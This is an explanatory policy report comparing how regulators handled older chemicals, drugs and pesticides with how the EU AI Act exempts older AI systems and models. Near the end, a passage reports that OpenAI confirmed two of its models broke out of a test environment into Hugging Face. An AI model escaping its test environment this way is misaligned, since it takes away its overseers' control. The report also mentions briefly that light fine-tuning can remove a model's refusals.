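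The most recent figures, reported in ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), cover 2021 to 2025. In those five years ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 registrations and issued 1,198 decisions with 6,693 requests for data. One decision can apply to many companies, so the number of decisions doesn't show how many registrations had gaps. By the end of the period ECHA had checked 34.5 percent of registrations for chemicals above 100 tonnes a year.

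ECHA's summary of the report, reposted by Certifico (2026), still lists the availability and quality of data as a problem, along with companies that are slow to update their files. According to the summary, the agency now focuses on searching the database for groups of chemicals that need action, and it finds them faster than before. Such searches would hardly be possible without the registrations, even imperfect ones.

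Imports are another weak point. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that in 2,603 checks, inspectors in 29 European countries found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Inspection is harder when online shops send small parcels directly to customers. European manufacturers that paid for their data have good reason to resent competitors that did not.

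### Why the EU dropped its plan to revise REACH

The Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH, partly to get better registration files and stop illegal imports. It postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 its internal review board rejected a first version, and on April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported. Roswall said that reopening the law would not help "at a point where we need certainty and predictability", according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. Chemical companies in Europe were facing high energy costs and strong foreign competition.

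The Commission can still amend the technical annexes through committees of national experts, without a vote in Parliament. It could use this route to ask for more data on chemicals sold in small amounts, but a duty to register polymers now looks unachievable. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, noted that in September 2026 it was still unclear which changes the Commission would pursue. One possible change is a safety factor for people's combined exposure to many chemicals, which current assessments, done one substance at a time, mostly leave out.

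The grandfathering problem came back in Britain after it left the EU. Britain set up its own version of REACH and let companies carry over their European registrations and submit the full data later. At the end of 2025 most British files still contained little data, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. The regulator therefore concentrated on substances that had no EU registration before 2021, and completed 13 checks in 2025. Many of the missing studies are in the EU's files, which Britain lost access to when it left.

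### How Canada sorted its chemicals

Canada started from a list much like the TSCA Inventory. Its Domestic Substances List held about 23,000 chemicals that companies had used in the country in the mid-1980s. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999 gave the government seven years, until September 2006, to go through all of them. Officials called this categorization. They did not try to work out how much harm each chemical did. They asked a few simple questions and flagged a chemical for further work if it met either of two conditions:

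- It was toxic to people or other organisms, and it was also persistent or bioaccumulative, meaning that it lasts in the environment or builds up in living things.
- Canadians were among the most likely to come into contact with it.

Regulations set numerical thresholds for some of these terms. A chemical counted as persistent if at least half of it remained after six months in water or soil, a year in sediment or two days in air. It counted as bioaccumulative if its concentration in an organism could reach 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Officials often had no measurements, so they relied on computer predictions like the ones EPA made for new chemicals.

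Canada finished sorting the chemicals on time, flagging about 4,300 and setting aside nearly 19,000. In December 2006 the government launched the Chemicals Management Plan, which aimed to deal with all the flagged chemicals by 2020. It began with those that looked most worrying.

For about 200 of these, the government published batches of names and gave companies several months to send in information. It warned that if it received nothing new, it would be inclined to find the chemical toxic under the law, which would let it impose controls. Missing data therefore counted against a chemical, rather than usually protecting it as under TSCA, and a company with reassuring results had a reason to produce them. One of the chemicals was bisphenol A, which manufacturers used in hard plastic baby bottles. Canada banned bottles containing it in 2010.

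By the early 2020s the Canadian government had assessed most of the 4,300 chemicals and found a few hundred of them harmful, although it missed the 2020 target for the rest. It assessed far more chemicals than EPA has under the Lautenberg Act, but it assessed many of them in groups, dismissed others after a short screening, and relied heavily on existing data. EPA's evaluations have to cover every use of a chemical and hold up in court.

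### What each method misses

REACH made companies responsible for providing data, while Canada's government kept most of that responsibility and quickly sorted the chemicals to decide which to examine. The two programs covered similar numbers of chemicals. Canada's was faster and probably cheaper, but it produced little new data on the chemicals it set aside. If a model wrongly predicted that a toxic chemical would break down quickly, the chemical could be set aside, and no company would have to run the test that would have exposed the error.

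Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 23,000 chemicals are seriously harmful and that the sort catches 80 percent of them. The 4,300 flagged chemicals then include 800 harmful ones, or about 19 percent, while the 18,700 others include 200, or about 1 percent. A regulator with money for 100 detailed studies would find about 19 harmful chemicals if it studied only flagged ones, and about one if it studied only the others. It makes sense to start with the flagged chemicals, but the 200 harmful ones that the sort missed would then stay on the market without anyone looking for them.

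Requiring companies to file data on every chemical should catch more of those 200, if companies do the tests properly and someone reads the results. The German reviews give reason to doubt both. REACH also cost companies far more than Canada's system did, including companies whose chemicals were harmless. A combination would probably work better than either method alone: a quick sort of all chemicals, a small set of required data on each one to catch sorting mistakes, and detailed tests for those that look worst. Both systems already did some of this, since REACH put high-volume and hazardous chemicals first and Canada demanded information from companies about its top priorities.

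Unlike TSCA, both laws also set deadlines for the whole list. Canadian officials had to finish sorting by September 2006, and European companies could no longer sell an unregistered chemical after May 2018.

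## How did the United States re-examine drugs and pesticides it had already approved?

Before REACH, the United States had already re-examined two other groups of products, under laws separate from TSCA. In 1966 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to re-examine thousands of drugs it had approved without proof that they worked. In 1988 Congress set up a new process for EPA to re-examine older pesticides. Both agencies finished most of the work, but much later than planned. In each review, roughly a third of the products or ingredient groups failed or dropped out.

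A company needed FDA's approval to sell a new drug and EPA's registration to sell a pesticide, so each agency could withdraw a product's license. EPA lacked this advantage under TSCA because existing chemicals had never needed a license.

### How expert panels graded old drugs

From 1938, US law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. A company now needed "substantial evidence" that its drug was effective, which meant well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Two years later, the same standard took effect for drugs approved since 1938. FDA therefore had to judge more than 3,400 approved drugs, according to its *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, and an even larger number of copies and close variants that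 companies were selling without separate approval.

FDA had too few doctors for this, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment, known as the Drug Efficacy Study. The Academy set up 30 panels, usually of six specialists each. Companies sent in their best evidence, and the panels also used published studies, FDA's files and their own clinical experience. They judged each claim for a drug separately, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections* describes. A drug could therefore pass for one disease and fail for another. The panels considered more than 16,000 claims, an average of over 500 per panel, and the study's final report came out in 1969.

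The panels used six grades, and FDA gave companies different amounts of time depending on the grade:

| Grade | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Substantial evidence supported the claim | The company could keep making the claim |
| Effective, but | The drug worked, but the panel had a reservation, such as a safer alternative | FDA required changes to the label |
| Probably effective | The claim needed more evidence | The company had 12 months to supply it |
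| Possibly effective | There was little evidence for the claim | The company had six months to supply more |
| Ineffective | There was no acceptable evidence | FDA moved to withdraw approval |
| Ineffective as a fixed combination | Nothing showed that each ingredient contributed | FDA moved to withdraw approval |

The panels worked much faster than EPA did under TSCA, but they had an easier job. They ran no trials, and many of the specialists had prescribed these drugs for years, whereas nobody had comparable experience with most industrial chemicals. The study resembled Canada's quick sorting of its chemicals, except that a poor grade gave the company a deadline.

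By 1984 FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. The law let FDA withdraw a drug for lack of substantial evidence that it worked, so missing data counted against the company, and FDA did not have to show that the 1,051 were useless.

### How the courts treated delay and demands for hearings

The panels graded the drugs in about three years, but FDA took much longer to act on the grades. In 1970 the American Public Health Association and the National Council of Senior Citizens sued the agency over the delay. In 1972, in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*, a federal judge in Washington ruled for them and ordered FDA to finish within four years, with more time for some medically important drugs. FDA missed the deadline, but by 1984 it had ruled on about 95 percent of the products.

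Companies could also slow FDA down by demanding hearings, which the law required FDA to offer before it withdrew a drug. A full hearing on each of a thousand products would have taken decades, so FDA wrote rules that granted a company a hearing only if it could first point to well-controlled studies supporting its drug.

An early dispute concerned Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics made by Upjohn. The Academy's experts had found no good evidence that the combination worked better than a single antibiotic, and one of the two had serious side effects. Upjohn argued that doctors had prescribed Panalba widely and successfully for years. In 1970 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that commercial success and doctors' approval were not substantial evidence by themselves, and that FDA could withdraw the drug without a hearing.

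The Supreme Court approved FDA's general approach in 1973, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. It reasoned that FDA could never clear ineffective drugs from the market if it had to hold a hearing on every one, including those with no real evidence in their favor. The decision stopped companies without serious evidence from using hearings only to gain time, but the Court ruled that Hynson, the company in the case, had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

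These rulings put FDA in a much stronger position than EPA had in the asbestos case, because a drug company had to produce good studies before FDA had to hear its witnesses.

The procedure could take a drug away fairly quickly from a company with no good evidence, but a company with some evidence might keep selling for decades without ever proving that its drug worked. FDA's policy is to let a drug stay on the market while its proceeding is open. In May 2026 FDA issued its final decision on certain combinations of estrogen and androgen hormones, in a case whose original file number dates from 1976. Five proceedings are still open, including one on Donnatal, a drug for bowel complaints that contains a barbiturate, and one on amphetamines.

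### How EPA made companies pay for missing pesticide data

Congress first told EPA to recheck older pesticides in 1972. In 1986, GAO reported that EPA had not completed a final reassessment of any of them. The agency could legally require data, but it had little money for the work and no firm schedule.

The 1988 amendments to the federal pesticide law supplied both. They covered pesticides that EPA had first registered before November 1, 1984. EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review* counts about 1,150 active ingredients, the substances in a pesticide that act on the pest, which EPA organized into 613 groups called cases. The process, called reregistration, had five phases:

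1. EPA published lists of the ingredients it would review.
2. Each maker said whether it wanted to keep its product registered, identified the missing studies and promised to supply them.
3. Makers summarized the studies they already had and pointed out any that suggested harm.
4. EPA looked for remaining gaps and ordered the studies needed to fill them.
5. EPA reviewed all the data and decided whether the pesticide could stay on the market, and under what restrictions.

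EPA had already started reviewing some of the most important food pesticides, and these went straight to the last phase. For the rest, companies had to do much of the early work, and EPA could order a study without first finding evidence of danger. If a company failed to deliver its data on time, EPA could suspend the product.

Congress also expanded EPA's power to charge companies fees, mainly to speed up reregistration, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Companies paid a one-time fee of up to $150,000 for an active ingredient and an annual fee for each product. The annual fee still gives companies a reason to give up products they no longer want. According to PolicyRisk's *EPA Cancels Pesticide Registrations Over Unpaid Maintenance Fees*, in October 2025 EPA canceled a group of registrations whose holders had not paid the annual fee, and the law did not require a hearing.

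EPA completed decisions on 384 of the 613 cases, the last of them in September 2008. In the other 229, every registration ended before EPA reached a decision. EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts* places these cancellations in the program's early years. At that stage, companies had to pay fees and commit to new studies, and EPA had not yet completed most of its reviews. So most of the 229 cases probably ended because companies did not think the data were worth the cost, rather than because EPA had found the pesticides dangerous.

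Individual products disappeared at an even higher rate. In the table, the pesticide products counted as kept include 3,491 whose labels EPA had amended but which still contained an ingredient awaiting a decision:

| Review | Total | Kept | Removed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1984 | 3,443 | 2,225 (65%) | 1,051 (31%) | 167 (5%) |
| Pesticide cases, 2008 | 613 | 384 (63%) | 229 (37%) | 0 |
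| Pesticide products, 2016 | 24,975 | 8,612 (34%) | 11,742 (47%) | 4,621 (19%) |

The cost of tests can remove a safe old pesticide that earns too little, just as it kept a safe new one off the market in Huber's example, so the pesticides that disappeared were not necessarily worse than those that stayed. Fruit and vegetable growers were the most likely to lose pesticides, because a maker may sell too little of a product for one small crop to justify the tests. In 1996 Congress gave makers of pesticides for small crops more time and stronger rights over their data.

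Reregistration also took about 20 years, roughly twice as long as Congress had planned. A decision about an ingredient has no effect on a farm until EPA approves new labels for the products that contain it, which added a further delay (last column of the table). Eight years after the last ingredient decision, EPA still had 4,621 products unfinished. It hoped to finish the conventional ones in 2026.

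### Why reregistration ended and the next review fell behind

Removal by default put pressure on pesticide companies, which could lose a product if they missed a deadline for data or fees. But it gave EPA no reason to hurry, because products stayed on sale when the agency was late. REACH avoided part of this problem because its registration deadlines applied whether or not the regulator was ready.

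Legal deadlines seem to have helped EPA finish its reviews. A law that took effect in 2004 required EPA to finish reviewing food-use pesticides by August 3, 2006, and the rest by October 3, 2008, according to an earlier edition of EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts*. EPA finished the last case a few days before the final deadline. In 1996 Congress had also given the agency ten years to recheck its 9,721 limits and exemptions for pesticide residues in food, starting with the pesticides that appeared most dangerous. Environmental groups sued over the pace, and a 2001 settlement added a court-approved schedule. EPA completed more than 99 percent of the decisions by August 2006 and the remaining 84 a year later.

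But a legal deadline does not always get reviews finished on time. Under the next program, called registration review, EPA must now review every pesticide every 15 years. The first deadline, October 1, 2022, covered 726 cases. A few days before the deadline, EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reported final decisions on 151 cases and interim decisions on another 431. EPA blamed the shortfall on late data from companies, lawsuits, urgent work on disinfectants during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the scientific difficulty of the remaining cases. Congress moved the deadline to October 1, 2026.

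By the end of September 2025, the list had grown to 799 cases, and EPA had reached final or interim decisions on 639 of them, according to its *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). That is 80 percent, the same share as three years earlier. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) put the number of final decisions at only about 150 in April 2026, mostly for disinfectants and products with low use or low toxicity.

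The Center is a conservation group that campaigns for stricter rules, and its count makes EPA's progress look smaller than it was, because an interim decision can already require new restrictions. EPA's count makes its progress look larger than it was, because before making a decision final, EPA still has to assess the risk to endangered species and sometimes consult two wildlife agencies. The whole process usually takes at least four years for each ingredient and sometimes more than 12. EPA was still finishing cases just before the 2026 deadline. On September 28 it issued its final decision on 4-CPA, a growth regulator for mung bean sprouts in which it had found no risks (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). But EPA had made only about 150 final decisions as of April, so it is very unlikely to have finished the rest by October.

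A shortage of money and staff is probably part of the reason. Annual fees on existing products go mainly toward these reviews, but fees cover only about a third of the whole pesticide program, and Congress pays for the rest. The law normally bars EPA from collecting some fees if Congress provides less than $166 million, so that fees don't replace public money. In fiscal year 2025, Congress provided about $138 million but let EPA keep charging those fees. The Center for Biological Diversity writes that the pesticide office had more than 900 full-time staff in 2004 and 520 in 2026.

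Congress may also postpone the deadline again. A House farm bill would move it to 2031. The House passed the bill 224 to 200 on April 30, 2026, after removing two other provisions, which would have protected pesticide companies from lawsuits and stopped towns from restricting pesticides (Coppess, *Chemical Collision*, 2026). It apparently kept the extension. In November, more than 170 groups were still urging Democratic leaders to remove pesticide provisions from the bill (SEJ, *Groups Urge Dems To Remove Farm Bill Items That Weaken Pesticide Safety*, 2026).

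The reviews seem useful when EPA completes them. EPA required new measures to reduce risk, such as lower application rates, protective equipment or buffer zones, in 392 of the 639 cases decided by September 2025. Many of these pesticides had already been through reregistration, so even a thorough review can leave problems that a later one finds. But the measures had taken full effect in only 89 cases.

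### How testing an old gout drug raised its price

The Drug Efficacy Study left out drugs that were on the market before 1938. One of them was colchicine, which doctors had long used to treat gout. By the 2000s, several US companies were selling cheap colchicine tablets that FDA had never approved. In 2006 FDA announced the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, a program to get such drugs approved or take them off the market. URL Pharma was the first company to seek full approval for colchicine, according to the magazine The Rheumatologist.

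URL Pharma paid for a one-week trial with 185 patients that compared a placebo with two doses of colchicine for a gout attack: 1.8 milligrams over one hour, or 4.8 milligrams over six hours. The low dose worked about as well as the high one and caused no more side effects than the placebo. In 2009 FDA approved URL Pharma's version, Colcrys, and gave the company three years of exclusive rights for gout and seven for a rare inherited fever. FDA later ordered the unapproved colchicine tablets off the market.

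Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, paid $0.24 for a colchicine pill in 2008 and $4.20 after the approval, adjusted for inflation and rebates, according to research by Natalie McCormick and colleagues reported by RheumNow. The price did not fall much when competitors returned. In 2019, more than six companies were making generic colchicine, but a pill still cost over $4.74. Manufacturing costs do not seem to explain this, because a pill that combined colchicine with another gout drug stayed at about 70 cents.

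Patients did get something for the money. Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, said in Formulary Watch that without the review, doctors would probably have continued the old standard of care and harmed patients. The review also drew attention to deaths among people taking normal doses of colchicine, many of whom were also taking an antibiotic that slows the body's removal of the drug. The new label warned about this. But Edward Fudman, a rheumatologist in Texas, told The Rheumatologist that the treatment the company had beaten in its trial was a high dose that nobody used anymore.

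Colchicine was an extreme case. Among drugs that went through the initiative, the median price increase within two years of approval was 37 percent, and shortages became more common and lasted longer. The government ended the initiative in November 2020, partly because of prices and shortages, then reversed that decision in 2021.

As in the HPV Challenge, a company has little reason to pay for tests if its competitors can use the results for free. FDA solved this for colchicine by giving one company a temporary monopoly. The pesticide law instead lets companies share the cost of a required study. A competitor that relies on another company's data generally has to pay that company, and an arbitrator can set the amount if the two disagree. This keeps more sellers in the market, although a small company may still find its share too expensive.

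The government could also have paid for the colchicine trial. U.S. Pharmacist (2020) reports that Medicaid spent $32.2 million on colchicine in 2017 and would have spent $2.1 million at the old prices. The difference of about $30 million would almost certainly have covered a one-week trial with 185 patients several times over.

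## Which AI systems does the EU AI Act exempt because they came first?

Before the EU wrote its 2024 AI Act, its chemicals law, REACH, had ended the exemption for existing chemicals by giving companies deadlines to register them. The AI Act sets a similar deadline for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It is more lenient with high-risk AI systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as safety parts of regulated products. A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the rules apply generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which may never happen.

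Article 111 of the Act contains these rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of that article. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems and, with them, the cutoff for the exemption.

### What happens to each group of older systems

Under the first paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of the EU's shared databases for border control, visas and asylum have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in place before August 2, 2027.

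The cutoff for high-risk systems is the date the rules start to apply, which is December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The original cutoff was August 2, 2026, so the Omnibus exempted another 16 months of new hiring and credit systems and another two years of new AI in regulated products. It did not change the August 2, 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by then even if they never change. A welfare agency's system for checking benefit claims will therefore have to meet the rules eventually, while a bank's system for scoring loan applicants may not.

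Under the third paragraph, providers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models had to comply from the day of release.

The Omnibus added a fourth paragraph, for systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video. Their providers must mark the output so that software can recognize it. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2. The European Commission had proposed February 2027, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The extra time covered only this marking. Companies that publish deepfakes had to disclose them from August, however old the software, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

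| Systems | On the market before | When they must comply | Form of exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the EU's large databases | August 2, 2027 | By December 31, 2030 | Later deadline |
| High-risk, listed areas | December 2, 2027 | After a significant design change | Until change |
| High-risk, regulated products | August 2, 2028 | After a significant design change | Until change |
| High-risk, for public authorities | The same two dates | By August 2, 2030 at the latest | Later deadline |
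| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 | Later deadline |
| Generators of synthetic content | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2026 | Later deadline |

None of these exemptions is permanent on paper, but an exemption until change can last as long as the provider leaves the design alone.

The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring make no exception for older systems. Most have applied since February 2025. Two more took effect on December 2, 2026, against AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. For developers, the new bans cover placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so it is not entirely clear how they apply to an image model released for download years ago. A company that uses such a model to make this material now breaks the law, however old the model is.

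### How one sale can exempt a whole product line

According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, those rules normally apply to each unit separately. A manufacturer cannot keep selling new units of an old design just because it sold one before the deadline. But under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before the cutoff can keep selling units of the same "type and model" with no new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide courts, but are not themselves binding.

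Suppose a company sells one employer a tool for ranking job applicants on November 15, 2027, 17 days before the rules for hiring systems take effect. The company can then sell the same tool to 500 more employers, in 2028 or 2035, without carrying out the risk management, documentation and human oversight that the Act requires for new tools. A competitor that first sells a nearly identical tool on December 3 has to do all of this before its first sale. Under the original cutoff, both companies would have had to comply. Because a single sale before the deadline is enough to qualify, the exemption also gives companies a reason to rush products out.

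The 2030 date might limit the advantage. If the first company also designed its tool for city governments, it would have to bring the tool up to standard by August 2030 and would probably sell the improved version to everyone.

A listing on the TSCA Inventory had a similar but broader effect, since any company could make a listed chemical. Recital 39 covers only one type and model, so a rival with its own version of the hiring tool would presumably be exempt only if it had sold that version before the cutoff.

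In other ways the AI Act exempts more than TSCA did. EPA could still order tests of an existing chemical or restrict it, though it rarely managed to. Under Article 111, the AI Act applies to an older high-risk system "only if" its design changes significantly. Read literally, this leaves regulators with no power under the Act over an unchanged private system, except to enforce the bans. They could still use laws on data protection, discrimination or product safety. EPA also had a list of the exempt chemicals. Providers of exempt AI systems do not have to register them in the EU's database of high-risk systems, so regulators may not know how many there are or who uses them.

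### What "unchanged" means for software

Unlike a chemical, which has the same structure in every batch, software may change every week as its provider updates it. The Omnibus contains little guidance on when such software loses its exemption. According to recital 39, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", yet only a "significant change" ends it. A minor change meets neither description, but is presumably allowed.

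The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". It defines this as a change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose and that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems because most of them will never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so they have no list of planned changes and no finding of compliance for an update to affect.

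Fixing a bug in the hiring tool would hardly count as a significant change. Letting the tool reject applicants automatically, when it previously only ranked them, probably would. Many updates are harder to classify. The company might retrain the tool every month on recent hiring decisions, which would leave the design the same but change which applicants rank highest. Or the tool might rely on a language model hosted by another company. If that company replaced the model with a new version, the tool could behave quite differently even though its seller had changed nothing.

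Small changes also add up. A company that updates its tool weekly would release about 140 versions between December 2027 and August 2030. A regulator that compared each version only with the previous one might never find a significant change, even if the company had rebuilt the entire tool by the end. Comparing each version with the one on sale at the cutoff would reveal the total change, but only if the company had kept that version.

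The exemption also discourages improvements, as a similar exemption did for old power plants. If the company learns that its tool ranks older applicants too low and that only a new model would fix the problem, switching models could make all of the Act's duties apply at once. But software that nobody improves usually loses its customers within a few years, so most exempt systems will probably change or disappear much sooner than an industrial chemical would. The exemption is likely to last longest for AI inside durable equipment, such as medical scanners, and for systems so embedded in a company's other software that replacing them is expensive.

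### Why the data protection authorities objected

Two EU bodies opposed the exemption from the start. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they objected to exempting systems already on the market. In a later opinion, before the Act passed, the EDPS called the exemption unclear and warned that some high-risk systems would never come under the Act. It wanted existing systems covered from the day the Act applied.

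In January 2026, the two bodies referred back to their earlier objection in Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the proposed Omnibus, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They acknowledged the reasons for a delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They also doubted that a movable deadline would give companies enough legal certainty. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled on fixed dates.

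In a related dispute, the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the providers consider harmless. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) advised against this because it would encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. The final law still requires registration, but with less information.

In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council defend the delay by saying that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They argue that providers would have faced much higher costs without standards to follow. The national authorities were certainly late. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point for enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had reportedly done so.

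This is a good reason to start the rules later, but it does not explain why systems sold in the meantime should stay exempt after the rules start. Once the standards exist, the provider of an older system can follow them too. The EU could have set a deadline for private systems to comply, as it did for systems used by public authorities.

The cost of retrofitting is a more convincing reason. A provider may no longer be able to reconstruct how it chose its training data five years earlier, and rebuilding a product to meet new design requirements can be expensive. But testing an old AI system, like testing an old chemical, costs roughly the same as testing a new one. A provider can check today whether an old hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The EU could have required such tests for older systems while exempting those systems from some of the paperwork.

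### What older general-purpose models must do

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of free open-source models can skip most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

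The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models these duties cover. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even if it took more compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk.

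The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is 60 times the lower threshold but 60 percent of the higher one. Its provider would have to document the evaluations it had done, but would not generally have to run new ones for systemic risk.

The Act does require retroactive evaluation of older models above the higher threshold. The Commission does not first have to show that a model may be dangerous, whereas EPA had to show this for an existing chemical. The provider has to comply by August 2027 or stop offering the model. As with REACH, the deadline does not depend on how quickly the regulator works.

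The Commission does not require providers to retrain models that were trained before the rules existed, or to make them "unlearn" particular material, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the training summary. This concession therefore seems to be about training data and copyright. It does not excuse providers of systemic-risk models from evaluating those models or reducing their risks.

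A provider can presumably avoid this work by withdrawing the model before the deadline, much as many pesticide makers gave up their registrations. However, downloaded copies of an open-weight model would stay in use.

### When an update makes a new model

Before the guidelines came out, nobody knew how the Act would treat an older model that a company modified after August 2, 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modified version should share the original model's later deadline. The law firm thought it would be "farcical" if adjusting a few parameters created duties that the original model did not yet have. It also pointed out that a company cannot usefully document changes to a model if nobody has documented the original.

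The Commission largely agreed for cases when the provider itself changes the model. It treats everything a provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model, and applies the later deadline throughout that model's life. A provider that released a model in May 2025 and has heavily retrained it since apparently has until August 2027 to bring every version into compliance. This loophole is fairly large, because developers can make a model much more capable after the first run, but it closes in August 2027 whatever the provider does. What counts as a "change" matters much more for high-risk systems, most of which have no final deadline.

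A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a modification significant if it used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. For the model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. In the example, not knowing the original compute would make the limit 60 times lower. A company above the limit generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also evaluate the modified model and manage its risks.

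The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the compute used to train the original model. Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals to help with harmful requests. The underlying criterion in the guidelines is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act against a small but dangerous modification. If it did, a company that had stayed well below one third could reasonably complain.

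### How older models could avoid the strictest duties

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if it concludes that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. Like EPA with existing chemicals, the Commission has to single out a model and justify its choice. But it can also demand information from providers and evaluate models itself, without first writing a rule as EPA had to.

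For older models, the bigger problem may be that the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds them, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. But the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification, and AI has advanced so quickly that many providers of models released before August 2025 could probably argue this convincingly by 2027.

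A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack in 2025 can still do so after better models are released, and users may since have found ways to get more out of it. The Commission's approach makes sense for deciding which new models deserve the most attention, but it could release older models from evaluation just as their deadline arrives.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

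On August 24 the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

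The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission left some providers out of the safety requests because it had been talking with them closely for months.

Some politicians wanted the office to be more active. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more.

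A provider that ignores a formal request can eventually face a fine. But if the office asks why a model from 2024 has no training summary or risk assessment, the provider can answer that neither is due until August 2, 2027.

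## Do American AI laws reach older and smaller models?

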